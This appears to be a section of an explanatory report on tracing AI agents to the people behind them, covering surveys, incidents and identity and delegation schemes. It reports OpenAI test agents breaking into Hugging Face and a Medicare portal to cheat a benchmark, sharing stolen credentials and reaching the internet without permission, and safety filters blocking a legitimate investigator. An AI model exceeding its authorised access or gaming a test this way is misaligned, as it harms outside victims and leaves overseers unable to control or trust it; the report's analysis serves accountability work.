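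Other studies have examined the text of posts instead. GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*, from a company that sells AI-text detection, found that AI had written most of its sample but that a few human posts drove a disproportionate share of the conversation. propensitylabs, in *Humans on Moltbook*, judged two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts likely to be human, mainly by asking a language model. The two results are compatible if human posts were rare but popular. But the text doesn't reliably show who directed a post, because a person can tell an agent what to argue and let it choose the words.

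Timing was more useful for linking accounts to one another. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's initial collection, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but admits that their comments were more varied than usual, which counts against a single operator. The accounts seem likely to have shared a script, but its owner remains unknown.

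### What companies believe about their own agents

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, reports that 68 per cent of organisations cannot clearly distinguish human from AI agent activity. The press has quoted this survey result more than any other. The survey ran online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and respondents to an online survey are not a random sample of companies.

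The wording matters more than the sample size. In Baron's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said that they could distinguish AI agents from humans "very clearly". The other 68 per cent include any who could do so fairly clearly. The report's summary and the press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), both omit the word "very". ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* also applies the figure to workers instead of organisations.

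In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that started them, which seems to contradict the headline. Most of the conflict comes from how Baron grouped the answers. The 69 per cent includes 44 per cent who only "somewhat" agreed, while the headline's 68 per cent includes everyone whose answer fell short of "very clearly". Counting only the firmest answers, 32 per cent said they could tell agents from humans and 25 per cent said they could trace an action to its source.

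Answers about how companies set up their agents are self-reported but closer to observation. Respondents could choose several options. Forty-three per cent said that their agents used shared service accounts, 36 per cent that each agent had its own identity, and 31 per cent that agents worked under a human user's identity. In that last group, logs might record an agent's actions as the user's, whatever respondents believe about their ability to read the logs.

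Companies were much more confident in other surveys. Arkose Labs reports that 98 per cent of enterprises felt confident that they could distinguish humans from AI agents, although 71 per cent also said it was critical to develop this ability urgently. Companies were less confident when asked about proof. Stojan reports that in a later Arkose Labs (2026) survey of 300 security leaders, only 26 per cent were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), in a survey for the identity company Strata, found that 84 per cent of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access.

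The 98 per cent looks too high given the traffic data. If nearly all legitimate agents arrive without verified disclosure, a company has to recognise them by their behaviour, and Akamai's model misclassified some ordinary human visitors as agents. Respondents may have been thinking of agents they had installed themselves, which are easier to recognise, but companies lose track of those too.

In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which TechIntelPro summarises, 68 per cent of respondents were highly confident in their view of the agents on their systems, yet 82 per cent had discovered unknown ones in the past year. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them reported both. The two answers can be consistent, because a company that finds an unknown agent may trust its search tools more afterwards. But before the search, the people responsible for monitoring the agent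 did not know it was running.

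## Incidents in which the actor was at first unknown

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got into the systems of two organisations that had not agreed to take part. One, Hugging Face, noticed within days but couldn't tell whose agents they were. The other, an Australian government agency, did not notice until OpenAI told it. In other recent cases, agents have done harm by doing what the person behind them wanted.

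### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents being tested were supposed to solve its problems in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its systems.

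Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, records what the victim knew by then. The company had logged more than 17,000 events. Within days, it was sure that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, and it thought the system was built on a tool for security research. It did not know whom the system was acting for, which language model the agents used, or whether that model was hosted or run privately by the attacker. It reported the case to law enforcement.

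*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agent took between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered them from the agent's own logs, which were still in an online workspace that the agent had used to run code. Most victims never see the attacker's side of an intrusion in such detail, but even a record this detailed does not by itself show who started the agent.

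Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the log. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

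On 17 July, the day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, but apparently nobody on either side of the conversation knew it.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity inside the company's research systems. They traced it to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials (secret keys that give access to an account or service) in an account at a third company, where the agents had been storing files, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its investigators knew the attacker had taken them. It told OpenAI that its investigation had also found the same third-company account and the network name of an OpenAI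 server.

The server name complicates the account that Chocron and colleagues give of this case. The traffic carried no standard identifier, but Hugging Face had the server name, which pointed to OpenAI. It is unclear when its investigators found the name or how they interpreted it. Alone, it would have been weak evidence, since OpenAI was a customer and an attacker could have planted the name. OpenAI is also cautious about the credentials. In its technical report, it treats the matching credentials as making a link possible, and the server name and shared account as further support.

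OpenAI linked the attack to its agents seven days after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. This was partly luck, because the alert on 19 July concerned new activity by agents that were still running. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI's staff might have had no reason to look.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff linked odd internal traffic to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call said it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the messages before it resumed the tests on 7 July. Information was split between teams at OpenAI, as well as between OpenAI and the victim.

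OpenAI attributes the intrusion to agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. Agents in separate test runs left credentials and results for one another, so one agent could finish what another had begun. Many of them also shared a single login to the internal service where they left their messages. This would have made it hard to divide the blame among individual agents, but the two companies never needed to do so. Hugging Face mainly needed to know which company could stop the agents.

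Once the link was known, Hugging Face inferred that the agents had been trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. Before 20 July, the obvious assumption was that a criminal or a hostile state wanted the company's data.

OpenAI (2026) made the link public on 21 July, in a post that credits its own security team with discovering the activity. Its technical report of 26 August gives Hugging Face's evidence a larger role. OpenAI had commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed warnings in May and June and the later attribution. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's account of those events, although Hugging Face took part in the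 exchange on 20 July and could contradict that account.

### The Medicare portal

In the second case, the agent was given a harmless task. OpenAI trains models on research questions that they should be able to answer from published statistics. One question, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. While working on it, an experimental model gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without being noticed by Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

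Two Information Age articles date the breach differently. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives 18 June. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, places it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. The table uses Australian dates.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew that an OpenAI agent had breached the portal |
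|---|---|
| 19 June | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, where nobody reads the message that day |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The public |

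OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident. It notified Services Australia 83 days after the breach. (Some counts give 84 because they use the San Francisco date for the breach and the Australian date for the notification.) OpenAI learned of the breach at most 54 days after it happened, then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay in telling the agency to "validating and investigating the facts".

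The email sat for about 35 hours because OpenAI had sent it at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for security reports from the public, which staff checked once a day. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

Better tracing would have done little to shorten these delays. Methods such as canaries help a victim who has noticed something find out who did it, but Services Australia had noticed nothing. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The agency had logs, which its staff later searched to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI admitted.

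They had good reason to check, because accounts of what the actor had done still conflicted well after everyone agreed on its identity. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public account at the end of September, as IT-Online reports it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had at first said that OpenAI's agents had behaved in an "entirely normal" way on three other Australian government websites and had seen only public information. OpenAI later reported that one of those sites, which publishes crime statistics for New South Wales, had returned configuration details and operational logs to a model. OpenAI also said it was unclear whether an agent should have been able to see some of the data it took from a health reporting system in Victoria.

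OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated 28 September, accepts that the models accessed government websites without authorisation. The apology doesn't settle who is legally responsible. ITPro reports that an Australian taskforce is considering whether anyone broke the law, and whether the law suits a case like this. Computer intrusion is a crime in Australia, but OpenAI says its model took actions the company did not intend.

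### Agents that attackers used as tools

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) announced in *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out by an AI agent. The agent altered personal data and gained access to invoices. According to Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026), the agency considers it significant that a third party apparently used the agent to link the stages of an attack. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* describes the agent as having gone rogue, which is nearly the opposite of the agency's account, in which the agent followed instructions.

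The agency has not publicly identified that third party. IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España* reports that the agency didn't name the language model either, but described it as well known. So the public knows that an AI acted, and roughly what kind, but not for whom. Even that is provisional, because the information came from the affected organisation and the agency had not yet analysed it. The agency also warned that a single notification doesn't establish a trend.

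If the model was hosted, its vendor may have information needed to identify the actor, as happened with an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Chocron and colleagues describe how the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets. Anthropic could use its logs to trace the activity to an account, but the account would not necessarily reveal who the agent was acting for. Chocron and colleagues still write of a "suspected" Chinese state-sponsored group, and a state that wants to spy in secret is unlikely to open an account in its own name.

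In another reported case, a lone operator used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. When an attacker divides the work between two vendors, either vendor might be able to find the account, but neither can see the whole attack from its own logs.

Attackers can also act faster than investigators can identify them. Biometric Update cites a report by Google's threat researchers, who watched a presumed attacker use an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and launch a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Hugging Face and OpenAI, two well-equipped companies that were willing to cooperate, took seven days to connect an attack with its source, enough time for one attacker to launch 28 such campaigns at six hours each.

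Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns Comet, a browser agent that did not identify itself. The principal is an ordinary customer who wants to buy something, and Comet usually serves that customer faithfully. Amazon knew whose product Comet was by the time it complained, but it objects to having to work this out for itself. The user might reply that a shop doesn't ask which browser a customer prefers, or whether a friend is helping. Part of the dispute is whether anyone has been harmed.

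### Comparing the times

The table below omits the Amazon dispute, because Amazon had already identified the product, and the Mexican case, because Chocron and colleagues mention it too briefly to show how anyone found the operator.

| Case | Whose wishes the agent followed | Time to attribution | Source of the decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | It went beyond OpenAI's | 7 days after the attack ended | Credentials that OpenAI found and Hugging Face recognised |
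| Medicare portal | It went beyond OpenAI's | 83 days after the breach | OpenAI's review of its earlier runs |
| Spanish data breach | Apparently an outside attacker's | No public attribution to a person or group | The affected organisation reported an agent; nothing public identifies the attacker |
| Espionage campaign | Those of a suspected state-sponsored group | The principal remains a suspicion | Anthropic, the vendor, which reported the campaign |

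The ranking depends on whether attribution time is counted from the harmful act or from the victim's discovery of it. Counted from discovery, attribution took days at Hugging Face, which knew it had a problem but not whose agents had caused it. It took no time in the Medicare case, because Services Australia learned of the breach and of OpenAI's part in it from the same email. The 83 days measure how long a harmful act stayed hidden, which is a different failure and needs a different remedy. Hugging Face needed a quick way to reach the right vendor, while Services Australia needed to detect the breach itself or, failing that, a vendor that checked its agents' work sooner and reported what it found.

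The first two cases are poor evidence that faithful service hides who is acting. OpenAI was the principal in both, and it wanted an honest test result in one and an answer from published statistics in the other. Its agents used methods it had not approved, which is a loss of control. The Medicare case gives some support to one part of the argument, the loss of witnesses. OpenAI had set so many tasks, and left its agents so free to choose their methods, that no employee knew what this agent had done until a search weeks later.

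The attackers' agents fit the claim better, because they did serve their principals. But those principals wanted to stay hidden, as attackers did long before AI. Showing that the agents made them harder to find would require a comparison with similar attacks by human teams. That comparison could also show that the agents made them easier to find, since the company running the model may keep a record of the agent's reasoning that a human team wouldn't leave.

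The most useful evidence for the claim would be a case in which an ordinary principal's loyal agent harms a stranger who can't find out whom it acted for. None of these incidents quite fits. The Amazon dispute involved an ordinary principal and a loyal agent, but the actor was known. Such a case might never become public, since the stranger could report little more than a nuisance from an unknown source.

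### Why the cases do not give a rate

These incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often agents act without anyone knowing whose they are, mainly because a case usually enters the record only after somebody has solved at least part of it. The Spanish breach is on the list because the victim recognised that the attacker was an AI. If the victim had taken the attacker for a human, the agency would have filed the case with its other breaches.

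The same problem makes the known times to attribution look too short. Suppose ten incidents happen on one day, and investigators solve the first after one month, the second after two, and so on up to ten. After three months, the three solved cases would average two months, but the average for all ten is 5.5. Most of the cases above are less than six months old, so incidents from the same period that will take a year to solve are not yet among them.

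Developers also supply many of the reports themselves. IT Masters Mag notes that Anthropic has disclosed four occasions on which its agents got into other organisations' systems, and Biometric Update notes that OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. These numbers partly reflect how hard each company looked and how much it chose to publish, so a developer that never reviewed its old runs would appear to have had no incidents. IT Masters Mag adds that, according to outside reports, OpenAI's agents had compromised more websites than the company admitted.

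Victims can also have reasons to stay silent. Before the Medicare breach became public, the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. That may have been sensible while staff were still repairing the system. But if both sides prefer to wait, outsiders will learn of an incident late or not at all.

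The known cases are not independent. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face incident led it to review its earlier runs. If Hugging Face had detected nothing and OpenAI's alert had not sounded, both incidents might still be unknown. The search also covered training and evaluation runs, in which OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. OpenAI says its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. That is the company's own measurement on a single test, but it is a reason not to apply a rate from internal runs to the agents customers use.

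The total number of incidents, including those nobody has reported, might be estimated the way ecologists count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here the two catches would be the incidents that victims find and those that developers find. Suppose victims reported 20 incidents in a year, developers reported 30, and 6 were on both lists. Developers would have found 6 of the victims' 20, or 30 per cent. If they found the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 100, of which 44 would be known.

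The method assumes that an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Large, noisy intrusions like the one at Hugging Face are probably more likely to appear on both, which would make the estimate too low. Someone would also have to recognise that a victim's report and a developer's report describe the same event, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did on 20 July. An agent whose operator runs the model on a private machine could never appear on the developers' list, so even a careful estimate would leave such agents out.

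## Identifying an agent and its principal before it acts

Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare stolen keys before they knew whose agents had carried out the July attack. An agent could instead show what it is and whom it acts for before it acts. Proposals range from a one-line notice that an AI is present to a public register of companies run by AIs. Revealing more about an agent makes it easier to hold someone to account but leaves its principal with less privacy.

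### A notice that an AI is present

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is an organisation that develops such a system or puts it into service. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty, and although they are not binding, regulators are likely to follow them. Fines for breaching the duty can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

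According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the guidelines require an agent to disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A provider who can't predict whether an agent will interact with people must build in disclosure for every situation where such interaction is reasonably likely. The duty extends beyond the agent's own user. National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the Commission's May draft already covered third parties the agent interacts with.

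On this reading, when the parent's agent writes to a dentist to move an appointment, the receptionist should learn that an AI wrote the message and that it acts for the parent. National Law Review's *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the receptionist must receive this information no later than the first contact. Signing the message "your assistant", adding a hidden watermark or including a line in the terms and conditions would not be enough.

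Providers can skip the notice when it is obvious that an AI is present, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. It reasons that people may know chatbots exist and still not recognise one in a particular conversation. The experiments on Turing's game support this, since even judges who knew one partner was a machine often mistook the human for the machine.

The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. Article 50 itself requires only disclosure of the AI, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that the guidelines go too far. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the article also applies only if the AI communicates directly with a natural person. An agent that only loads pages from a shop's server arguably doesn't. If so, many of the undisclosed visits that Arkose Labs counted could continue lawfully.

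Article 50 separately requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems on the market before August have until 2 December to comply, according to a European Commission press release (2026). Such a mark can help show that an AI wrote an email, but not which AI sent it or for whom.

A fraudster can also leave out the notice or name the wrong principal, and the dentist's receptionist has no way to check.

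### An identifier for one running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance an ID that others can check. It defines an instance roughly as one user's session with an AI system, together with its history. The eighteen Claudes in the home-network story would each have their own ID. Under this definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance.

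An ID has two parts. The identifier is a unique string that refers to the instance. The attributes are whatever else someone dealing with the instance might need to know, such as the company that runs it, its test results, earlier incidents, or the instance that started it. Chan and colleagues compare an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance and incident records. In the home-network story, an investigator who had the ID of any copy could have followed the links back to the original Claude.

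Existing labels are not enough to identify an agent and its principal. A user account separates one user's activity from another's, but it doesn't distinguish between two agents that work for the same user. An API token, the key a program uses to call an online service, usually identifies a user or device, and only at that service. Any program can also copy a name, so the householder could learn little from "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)".

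An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, but the encryption that already protects web traffic guards against this. An attacker could also invent an ID and claim that a reputable company had issued it. Digital signatures guard against this. The issuer signs the ID with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Finally, an attacker could attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent this, the issuer has to tie the ID to what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues suggest doing so by adapting existing standards for tracing the origin of digital content.

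Even a genuine ID is only as trustworthy as its issuer. When a large company hosts the agent, its customers may rely on the company's word. Someone who runs an open model at home would have to vouch for their own agent or find somebody else to do it.

An identifier alone shows only which agent is acting. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats linking the agent to a principal as a separate step, called identity binding. Someone first verifies the identity of a person or company and then links that identity to the agent or its actions. For instance, a telephone network could tag an agent's internet calls with the identity of whoever controls it. An intermediary could keep the name private until a court asked for it, or confirm only that some real person was responsible.

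### A purchase under a limited mandate

A shop may know whose agent it is dealing with but not what the agent is allowed to do. A delegation credential is a signed record of who authorised the agent, what they authorised it to do, and until when. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* cites South and colleagues (2025) for related work on proving who deployed which code. Arbel and colleagues describe how the limits could work in the home-network story, where Claude would give each of its copies a signed token with its own permissions. One copy could inspect the network settings but not change them, another could look into paid services but not buy them, and a third could approve purchases of up to $100.

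Suppose a runner wants new shoes. She signs a mandate that allows one agent, identified by its public key, to spend up to $100 on running shoes and their delivery before midnight on Friday. The agent finds a pair for $80. It signs the order with its own private key and sends it to the shop along with the mandate.

The shop first uses the runner's public key, which her bank or another body vouches for, to confirm that she signed the mandate. It then confirms that the agent's signature matches the key named in the mandate, and compares the order with the limits on price, goods and time. Finally, it asks the body that tracks mandates whether the runner has cancelled this one.

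The agent then starts a sub-agent to arrange delivery and signs a narrower mandate for it, covering courier services up to $15 before Thursday evening. The courier firm checks both mandates, because the agent can only pass on authority it has.

| Step | What each party learns | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| The runner signs the mandate | The agent learns its limits; the shop knows nothing yet | None for the shop |
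| The agent sends its order | The shop sees a claim about which agent this is and who authorised it | All three, but only as claims |
| The shop makes its checks | The shop learns that the mandate is genuine and covers the order; the body that tracks mandates may learn where the runner shops | Which agent, and for whom |
| The sub-agent books a courier | The courier sees the chain from the runner to the sub-agent; the shop need not know that the sub-agent exists | Which agent, and for whom |

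The checks don't fully establish whether an AI acted, because they prove only that someone held the agent's private key, and the runner could have used that key herself. This hardly matters to a shoe shop, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether a person had written a message.

The shop may not need the runner's name either. The mandate could show only that a verified customer of a certain bank had authorised the purchase. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop confirms that the card is valid and the bank doesn't reveal who the cardholder is unless a court requires it to.

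Sub-agents can together exceed an agent's spending limit even if each stays within its own. Suppose the runner's agent, which has a $100 mandate, gave three sub-agents mandates of $60 each. Three shops, each checking only one mandate, could each approve a $60 order, and the runner would owe $180. To prevent this, the agent's software could refuse to issue mandates that add up to more than $100, or the runner's bank could keep a running total.

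None of these checks tests whether the agent is loyal. The order would still pass if the agent had favoured a seller that had a deal with the agent's developer, like the shopping agent in Riedl and Desai's example, or if it had followed instructions hidden on a web page and bought the wrong pair. A valid credential proves only that the runner gave the agent authority to spend, though the limit does cap her loss at $100.

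### China's split between identity and agent

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a system in China that goes further than keeping the principal's name from the shop. It splits the information about who owns an agent between two government bodies, so that neither can identify the owner alone.

The owner first proves their identity through a service of the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face scan. The ministry then gives the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, a reference number for that person but no name. It gives each organisation a different number for the same person, so they can't use the numbers to compare their records.

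The owner then registers each agent's public key with the Center. The agent receives a credential that shows it has a verified principal but omits the name and the reference number. When a service requires identification, the agent uses the credential to produce a new proof, and the service keeps a copy.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the owner's identity | Any record of the agent |
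| State Information Center | The reference number and the agent's key and address | The owner's identity |
| Shops and other services | The agent's address and proofs of its calls | The reference number and the owner's identity |

To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match that number to a person. Only the authority sees which person is linked to which agent. A thief who stole the records of a shop, the Center or the ministry alone would find no names linked to agents.

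This protects owners against companies much better than against the state. Both agencies belong to the same government, and their separation depends on law and procedure, with no technical barrier to stop an authority that can compel both. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that a cryptographic design requiring several parties to cooperate to recover a name would resist abuse better, but argues that it would have required rebuilding the national authentication service.

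The same separation has other drawbacks. Nobody can combine the two agencies' logs to check whether past traces were proper, because that person would then hold both halves. Owners get no notice when someone has traced them. Victims can't look up an agent's owner themselves. They have to persuade an authority to start a trace, which may be hard if they lost only a small sum. A shop that bans an abusive agent can't ban its owner, who can register another agent.

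The design also identifies sub-agents poorly. They can share their parent's credential and signing key, so their signatures look the same as the parent's. If all eighteen Claudes in the home-network story had shared one credential and key, a trace would have led to the householder without showing which Claude had acted.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose putting a company between the agent and its owner. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, can own property, make contracts and go to court, and it must have identifiable human owners. When someone creates an A-corp, an AI manager receives a master key that can commit the company to anything the law allows. The manager can then issue other AIs narrower tokens, like those in the shoe purchase.

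Anything an AI does with a valid key counts as the A-corp's act. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee exceeded their authority, but an A-corp could not, because the law would not recognise the AIs inside it as separate agents, so a court would not need to decide how many Claudes there were.

A national register would list the owners and public keys of every A-corp. It could also list the limits on each key, such as a maximum of $10,000 per contract, a restriction to a particular market or an expiry date. Before dealing with an agent, a business would check its signature and permissions against the register, much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

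The register is meant to provide thin identity by letting people trace an act to an owner. But finding the owner doesn't guarantee that the victim gets paid. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they put into the company. If an A-corp with $1,000 caused $50,000 of damage, the victim might recover only $1,000. Courts could make an owner pay personally in some cases, such as when the owner had given the company too little money for its activities or had ordered the wrongdoing.

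The argument about thick identity is more ambitious. AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager who shared its key with an AI that had different goals could lose everything. For example, a Claude instructed to book a flight to Istanbul might meet another instructed to book one to Copenhagen. The first could let the second research cars to the airport, but not let it spend money on flights. A-corps that shared their keys carelessly would run out of money and disappear. The survivors would tend to act as if they had one coherent set of goals, without anyone having to read those goals from a model's weights.

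This is an elegant way around a hard problem, but it is untested. It assumes that the AIs plan far enough ahead to protect the company's assets. Competition also removes companies that lose money, whether or not they obey the law, so an A-corp that defrauded strangers would prosper as long as its victims did not trace the fraud to it. Coherent goals make a company easier to deter, but investigators still have to catch it when it breaks the law.

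Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that AIs lack human desires and fears as they do when discussing penalties, by saying that an agent need not be conscious to respond to incentives. They also consider whether AIs would create a new A-corp for every task to escape responsibility. They expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage this, and think that changing companies so often would disrupt the company's work. The deterrent effect depends on how high those costs are, and a fee high enough to deter someone from creating 1,000 disposable companies might also deter a householder who wants one agent to manage the Wi-Fi.

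Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials beforehand. Some agents will lie, some buyers and sellers both prefer secrecy, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. The proposed law would therefore require agents that take significant actions to register, and would require businesses to check them. A milder version would apply only to areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

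It is less clear how public the owners' names would be. Arbel and colleagues want a register that discloses ownership and publicly records changes in it, but also say an agent's credential need not reveal the principal to the other party in ordinary dealings. If anyone can search the register, leaving the principal's name off the credential does little to protect their privacy.

### What exists in 2026

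Much of the underlying technology is old. OAuth 2.0, the standard for granting limited access to accounts, dates from 2012. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a growing set of tools built for agents or adapted to them, including the Model Context Protocol, whose specification has a revision dated 28 July 2026. The Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents from different organisations exchange messages. Products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID help a company track its own agents.

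*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that these tools can establish that an agent exists and that a system gave it permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the permission had the right to do so. For example, an employee with no authority to sell the company's vans might give an agent a technically valid token to sell them. The paper proposes an independent legal register that links each AI system to at least one identified legal person, but lists testing in practice among its open questions.

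| Method | In use or in force | Still missing or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A legal duty in the EU since 2 August 2026 | A binding duty to name the principal |
| Agent identifier | Signed requests from ChatGPT Agent; company systems for managing their own agents | An ID for every instance that any outsider can check |
| Delegation credential | OAuth tokens with a scope and an expiry | Tokens that establish who is legally responsible |
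| Split knowledge | Built in China, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 | Published results from use; recognition in other countries |
| Algorithmic corporation | Nothing directly; Wyoming and Tennessee recognise some organisations governed by software | The legal form, the register and the duty to use them |

China's system is the most complete of the larger schemes, but the account of it comes from people at the organisations that built and run it, and describes it before its launch. They have promised to report how often authorities trace an owner, if the government allows them to publish the figure. They warn that a low figure could mean the system deters abuse or that few people use it.

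### Privacy and exclusion

If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, the services it deals with can link their records. A pharmacy, a bookshop and a clinic could together build a profile of the agent's owner. They may not even need the owner's name, since the appointments an agent books for a household can reveal which household it is. Using a new identifier for each task would prevent much of this, but a record of past misconduct would then no longer follow the agent. There is therefore a tradeoff between attribution and privacy, even if everyone behaves well.

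*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* compares the Chinese design with the EU's digital identity wallet, which lets users decide what to disclose each time. The wallet protects people better from the state, but users can avoid responsibility by disclosing nothing. The paper suggests that a country choose between the two based on whether companies or the government pose the greater threat. It advises against building the Chinese design where courts don't effectively restrain the authority that traces people. It does not take a position on whether China's courts provide that restraint.

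That seems the right test, but a country can pass it when it builds the system and fail it later. A future government would inherit a register of who owns which agents, and authorities may gradually extend tracing from serious crimes to minor ones. Designs that store less information, or delete it sooner, offer some protection, but they also leave less for an investigator who starts months after the act.

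Requiring credentials can also exclude people. Someone without official ID might be unable to register an agent, and a foreigner's credential might not be accepted. Chan and colleagues recommend that services still admit agents without an ID, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they can make. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that organisations should admit only registered agents.

Much of this disagreement could be settled by making identification requirements depend on the stakes of the transaction. There is little reason to ask who sent an agent that reads a train timetable, but one that transfers money or telephones strangers can do much more harm. China's system already lets services choose whether to ask for proof, and registration is voluntary. But if most useful services required proof, people would have little choice about registering.

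### Borrowed identities and agents that never enrol

Someone other than the owner can use a genuine credential. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents took credentials from Hugging Face, and a stolen agent key would be just as useful to a thief. Short expiry times and narrow permissions limit the damage. Under the A-corp scheme, the company would be responsible for whatever a thief did with its key. This gives the company a strong reason to guard the key, but it also means an innocent owner could lose money.

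Fraudsters can also pay someone to register for them. In the Chinese system, a person passes the face scan once and can then register any number of agents. A criminal who paid one stand-in could run a thousand agents in that person's name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* predicts a black market in verified identities, like those that arose under earlier real-name schemes. Requiring a new face scan for each agent would make this fraud more expensive, but would also burden honest owners.

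Some agents will never be registered, because a person can run an open model at home and give it no identifier. A shop might decide to turn away every agent without a credential, but it first has to recognise that a visitor is an agent, and an unregistered agent can pretend to be a person.

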